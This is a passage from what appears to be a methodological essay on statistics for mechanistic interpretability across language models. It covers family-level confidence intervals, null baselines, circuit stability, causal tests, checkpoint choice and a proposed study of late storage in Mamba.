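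$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{run}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{prompt}}}{Rn}.$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.2 between runs and 1 between prompts. One run with 1,000 prompts gives a standard error of 0.20. Ten runs with 100 prompts each use the same number of measurements but reduce the standard error to 0.07.

The same mistake is easy to make when comparing models in pairs. Trott correlated the development of previous-token heads in every pair of 36 Pythia models, which gives 630 correlations, and then used a regression to find which pairs were most alike. But each model appears in 35 of the pairs, so the correlations aren't independent and the regression's standard errors of 0.002 are probably too small. Resampling whole models instead of pairs would give more realistic standard errors.

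For a claim about model families, the unit is an independently developed family. Suppose a mechanism turns up in $k$ of $n$ families sampled at random. The exact 95 per cent interval for its true frequency runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$, where

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^i(1-p_L)^{n-i} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^i(1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.025.$$

When every family tested has the mechanism, the upper limit $p_U$ is 1. If three of four families have it, the interval is about 0.19 to 0.99, so the mechanism could be in a fifth of all families or in nearly all of them. If ten of ten have it, the interval is 0.69 to 1. A researcher would need to find the mechanism in 36 of 36 families to raise the lower limit above 0.9.

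Those figures assume that the families are independent, and many aren't. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-8B, for example, share a base model. Developers also distil models by training one on another's outputs, which could pass on some of the original model's behaviour. If ten models come from only four independent lines of development and all have the mechanism, the count should be four of four, and the lower limit falls from 0.69 to 0.40. Whether shared training data is a problem depends on the question. Pythia and Mamba share data, which makes them better for isolating the effect of architecture, but they count only once towards a claim about what different data sets produce.

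The interval doesn't correct for biased sampling either, and researchers tend to pick models that are easy to run.

### Measures, baselines and ceilings

Researchers should define what counts as a match before they look for one, because the definition can determine the result. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports that the overlap between circuits changes with which subgraph is reported, how strictly it is pruned and whether the comparison is between individual components or something coarser. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) advise testing several levels. They cite evidence that separately trained SAEs can occupy much the same subspace even when their individual features differ. This would count as a failure to replicate if researchers compared individual features, but as a success if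 they compared subspaces.

Researchers may also be able to compare mechanisms without first describing them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) treats two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent, and estimates this equivalence for transformer-based models. This could avoid arguments over what to call a head, though we wouldn't learn from a positive result what the shared mechanism is.

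The null baseline has to go through the same search as the real comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain and found apparent responses to photographs of people, because they hadn't corrected for the number of places they tested. The paper reproduces the problem in a BERT model with random weights. Several directions in its activations correlated with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences at $p < 0.05$, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests should remove the correlations, but the probe's accuracy needs to be compared with a random-weight baseline.

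Besides random weights, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests other nulls, such as randomising a single block, rotating a representation at random, or using a partly trained checkpoint. Randomising one block tests whether a result depends on what that block learned. Correction for multiple testing also matters more in larger models, which have more components to test. Testing all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B at the 5 per cent level would produce about 51 false positives if none of them mattered. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists methods for this kind of screening among the contributions statisticians could make.

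For features, the similarity between retrained SAEs or between retrained models gives a natural ceiling, as in the comparison of Pythia and Mamba. For circuits, a first ceiling is the similarity between circuits found in the same model on different prompts. Méloux and colleagues resampled each prompt set 100 times with replacement, and the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.56. With new prompts from the same generator, the average was 0.79. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average under resampling is above 0.8.

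A low stability figure can mean that the circuit was a poor explanation to begin with. On the indirect-object task, the instruction-tuned Llama's circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69 per cent of prompts. Jaccard similarity also falls sharply when small circuits differ by even one edge, since two three-edge circuits that share two edges score only 0.5. The 0.8 threshold doesn't test whether a circuit would recur in a new training run. *Certified Circuits* (2026) can give formal guarantees of stability by repeatedly subsampling the data, but these guarantees also cover only the choice of data for one model.

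The choice of threshold affects how many measurements a study needs. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) finds that the number needed to certify a claim about a circuit grows as the inverse square of the distance between the true score and the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, certifying a true score of 0.81 would take about 100 times as many measurements as certifying a score of 0.9.

### A causal test that doesn't reuse the match

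Two features that fire together may still have different effects, so a study of shared mechanisms must also intervene on the features. The intervention should use new prompts and measure an outcome that was not used to match the features. If a researcher picks heads because ablating them lowers the score for "Mary", repeating that test will give the same result and add no evidence that the heads share a mechanism.

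Removing a component may also fail to show what it does. Hu and colleagues note that in zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts song immediately, while permanently damaging it disrupts song only temporarily. The sudden change also disturbs other regions. In neural networks, backup heads can cause the opposite problem by masking the effect of an ablation. Hu and colleagues recommend deriving predictions from the component's supposed function, including which quantities should change and which should stay the same.

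*Position* (2026) argues that interpretability researchers often report a good faithfulness score instead of stating the assumptions behind their causal claims. It recommends that they state those assumptions and test at least one. For example, patching a direction can change a model's answer by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use. A researcher could check for this by testing whether natural changes in that direction also predict the answer.

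Small networks make stricter tests practical. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud registered predictions about a mechanism in simple recurrent networks before generating the test data. A blind test on 300 newly trained networks separated those with and without the predicted property almost perfectly (area under the ROC curve 0.97). Thirteen of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds, which shows that the procedure can reject hypotheses. No one could feasibly train an 8-billion-parameter model 300 times for this purpose, but researchers can register predictions for models of any size.

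### The Mechanistic Validity criterion

Mechanistic Validity is an online framework for judging claims about circuits. Its main pages list no author, and the project behind it is also testing its own circuits. Its Criterion E6, *Cross-Architecture Generalization*, requires a mechanism to appear in at least one other model family. If the mechanism was found in GPT-2, finding it in Pythia-160M would count, but finding it in another size of GPT-2 would not. Researchers must also state how the models differ, how they decide that two components match, and what score they would expect by chance.

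The reporting rules are useful, but one further family is a weak requirement. The model in which researchers discovered the mechanism can't count as a test, so they have one success in one attempt, which gives an exact 95 per cent interval of 0.025 to 1 for the share of families with the mechanism. Researchers can also meet the criterion despite failures in other families. If a mechanism occurs in 30 per cent of families, a researcher who tries three has a 66 per cent chance of finding it at least once ($1 - 0.7^3$). Naming the families in advance and reporting every result would fix this.

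Despite its name, the criterion can be met by a model family with the same architecture but different training data or a different training procedure. Passing therefore shows that the mechanism isn't unique to one family, but not that it is independent of architecture.

The suggested measures also have problems. One measure is a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between directions in the heads' $W_{OV}$ matrices. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M both have 768 dimensions, but their coordinates needn't correspond, so two heads that do the same job could score close to zero. Gemma-2B has more dimensions, so the cosine isn't defined without a map between the models. Mechanistic Validity's *External Validity* instead gives a cosine of 0.6 or a Jaccard similarity of 0.4 as examples, and acknowledges that the field has no agreed standard. Computing Jaccard similarity requires first deciding which heads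 are the same. The copy score avoids both problems because it measures whether a head that attends to "Mary" promotes "Mary", a behavior that has the same meaning in any transformer.

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the indirect-object circuit lists the circuit's presence in Pythia as unknown, although Tigges and colleagues had already described a similar three-step circuit in Pythia-160M. Their result might still not meet the case study's standard, because they didn't compare the attention heads they identified with randomly chosen ones.

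### Choosing checkpoints

Studies of training have to decide when to look as well as which models to look at. Much of the change happens early, so checkpoints at equal intervals waste most of their number on the later stages. With logarithmic spacing, each checkpoint comes a fixed factor $r$ after the last, and covering steps $a$ to $b$ takes about

$$1 + \frac{\ln(b/a)}{\ln r}$$

checkpoints. Doubling from step 1 to step 143,000 takes about 18. That is enough to find the period of interest but not to order two events within it. Adding checkpoints at a factor of 1.2 between steps 256 and 4,096 takes about 16 more. Pythia's published checkpoints double up to step 512 and then come every 1,000 steps. This leaves the wide gaps around step 1,000 that limited Trott's results on timing, while the last checkpoints are less than 1 per cent apart.

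A study can compare models at the same number of training tokens or at the same loss. Matching by tokens tests whether the same amount of text produces the same mechanism, while matching by loss tests whether models that predict equally well have the same mechanism. The results can differ. If a circuit appears after 1 billion tokens in a large model and 2 billion in a small one, but both have the same loss when it appears, then it appears earlier in the large model by tokens and at the same point in both by loss.

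Loss per token isn't comparable between tokenizers, so it needs converting to bits per byte:

$$\mathrm{BPB} = \frac{L}{\ln 2}\cdot\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}}.$$

A loss of 2.8 nats with four bytes per token is 1.01 bits per byte, and a loss of 3.4 with five bytes per token is 0.98, so the second model predicts slightly better. Aligning models by loss is also a problem when the mechanism being studied lowers the loss, as induction heads do. Two models at the same loss are then more likely to both have the mechanism or both lack it, so the alignment partly produces the agreement that the researcher wants to test. Reporting both alignments is safer.

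Another option is to focus on checkpoints around a change in behaviour, as Bayazit and colleagues did with jumps in grammatical accuracy. However, many features change during the same period, and any of them may seem to explain the jump. A researcher could choose the checkpoints using one seed and test the explanation on others. They could also include a period in which accuracy stays flat, because a feature that changes just as much then is a poor explanation of the jump.

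### Matching images with text

Comparisons between modalities need stimuli that carry the same information. Otherwise, a difference between the image and text circuits may come from details that the caption omits. One solution is to vary the same single feature in both modalities. For example, the researcher can pair a photograph of a dog on grass with one of a cat on the same grass, and the caption "a dog on grass" with "a cat on grass". Patching between the members of each pair then isolates the effect of the animal. The image and text versions should also be about equally difficult, which the researcher can check by comparing the model's accuracy and its preference for the right answer on each.

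Scale is harder to match across modalities. An image encoder may have 89 million parameters and a language model 8 billion, and an image may occupy hundreds of positions while a sentence occupies ten. Testing both modalities in one vision-language model removes the difference in parameters but not in positions. Circuit sizes therefore need a baseline for each modality, such as random circuits with the same number of components at each kind of position. If the study uses separate models, testing several sizes of each would show whether a gap between modalities is larger than the gap between a small and a large model of the same kind.

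### A study of late storage in Mamba

Mamba's tendency to store information one token late has been found in only two models, so it would be a good subject for a study of several models. For an induction sequence A B … A, the hypothesis would be that most Mamba training runs produce models that store the pair A B at the position after B, whatever the data, and that transformers trained the same way don't.

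The study would cross two architectures, Mamba and a Pythia-style transformer, with two data sets, English web text and computer code. Ten seeds for each combination make 40 runs. All models would have about 160 million parameters and the same tokenizer, and for each seed, both architectures would see the training text in the same order. Depth would still differ, because a Mamba layer has fewer parameters than a transformer layer. Ten billion tokens per run should be enough, since induction heads usually appear by 5 billion. At six operations per parameter per token, the total is about $4 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or roughly 270 hours on one GPU that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second.

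In each finished model, the researchers would measure how far the score for B falls when they replace what one position passes on to later ones. In Mamba, this is the input to the state, and in the transformer it is the keys and values that attention reads. They would choose the layer with the largest effect on separate prompts, then compute

$$D = \frac{E_{+1} - E_0}{|E_{+1}| + |E_0|},$$

where $E_0$ is the fall for B's own position and $E_{+1}$ the fall for the next. A run stores late if $D$ is above 0.5, which means that the later position matters at least three times as much. The combined effect also has to be larger than in any of the untrained copies after the same search over layers. Repeating the measurement on new prompts would show how often the same model gets the same label, which sets the ceiling.

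The causal test would use new prompts with two pairs, A B and X Y. The researchers would take the activation from a prompt in which D followed A and insert it at the position that $D$ favours. The model should then continue A with D but still continue X with Y. If the continuation of X also changes, the intervention has disturbed more than the stored pair.

The claim passes if at least nine of the ten Mamba runs store late on each data set and at most one of the ten transformers does. Nine of ten gives an exact interval of 0.55 to 1 for the true frequency, so late storage would be typical of the recipe. The claim is false if no more than one Mamba run stores late on either data set and swaps at B's own position work in the others, because the upper limit is then 0.45. If nine or more transformers also store late, architecture doesn't explain the delay. If five of the ten Mamba runs store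 late, the true frequency could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.81, and the researchers would have to train more models before generalizing about Mamba.
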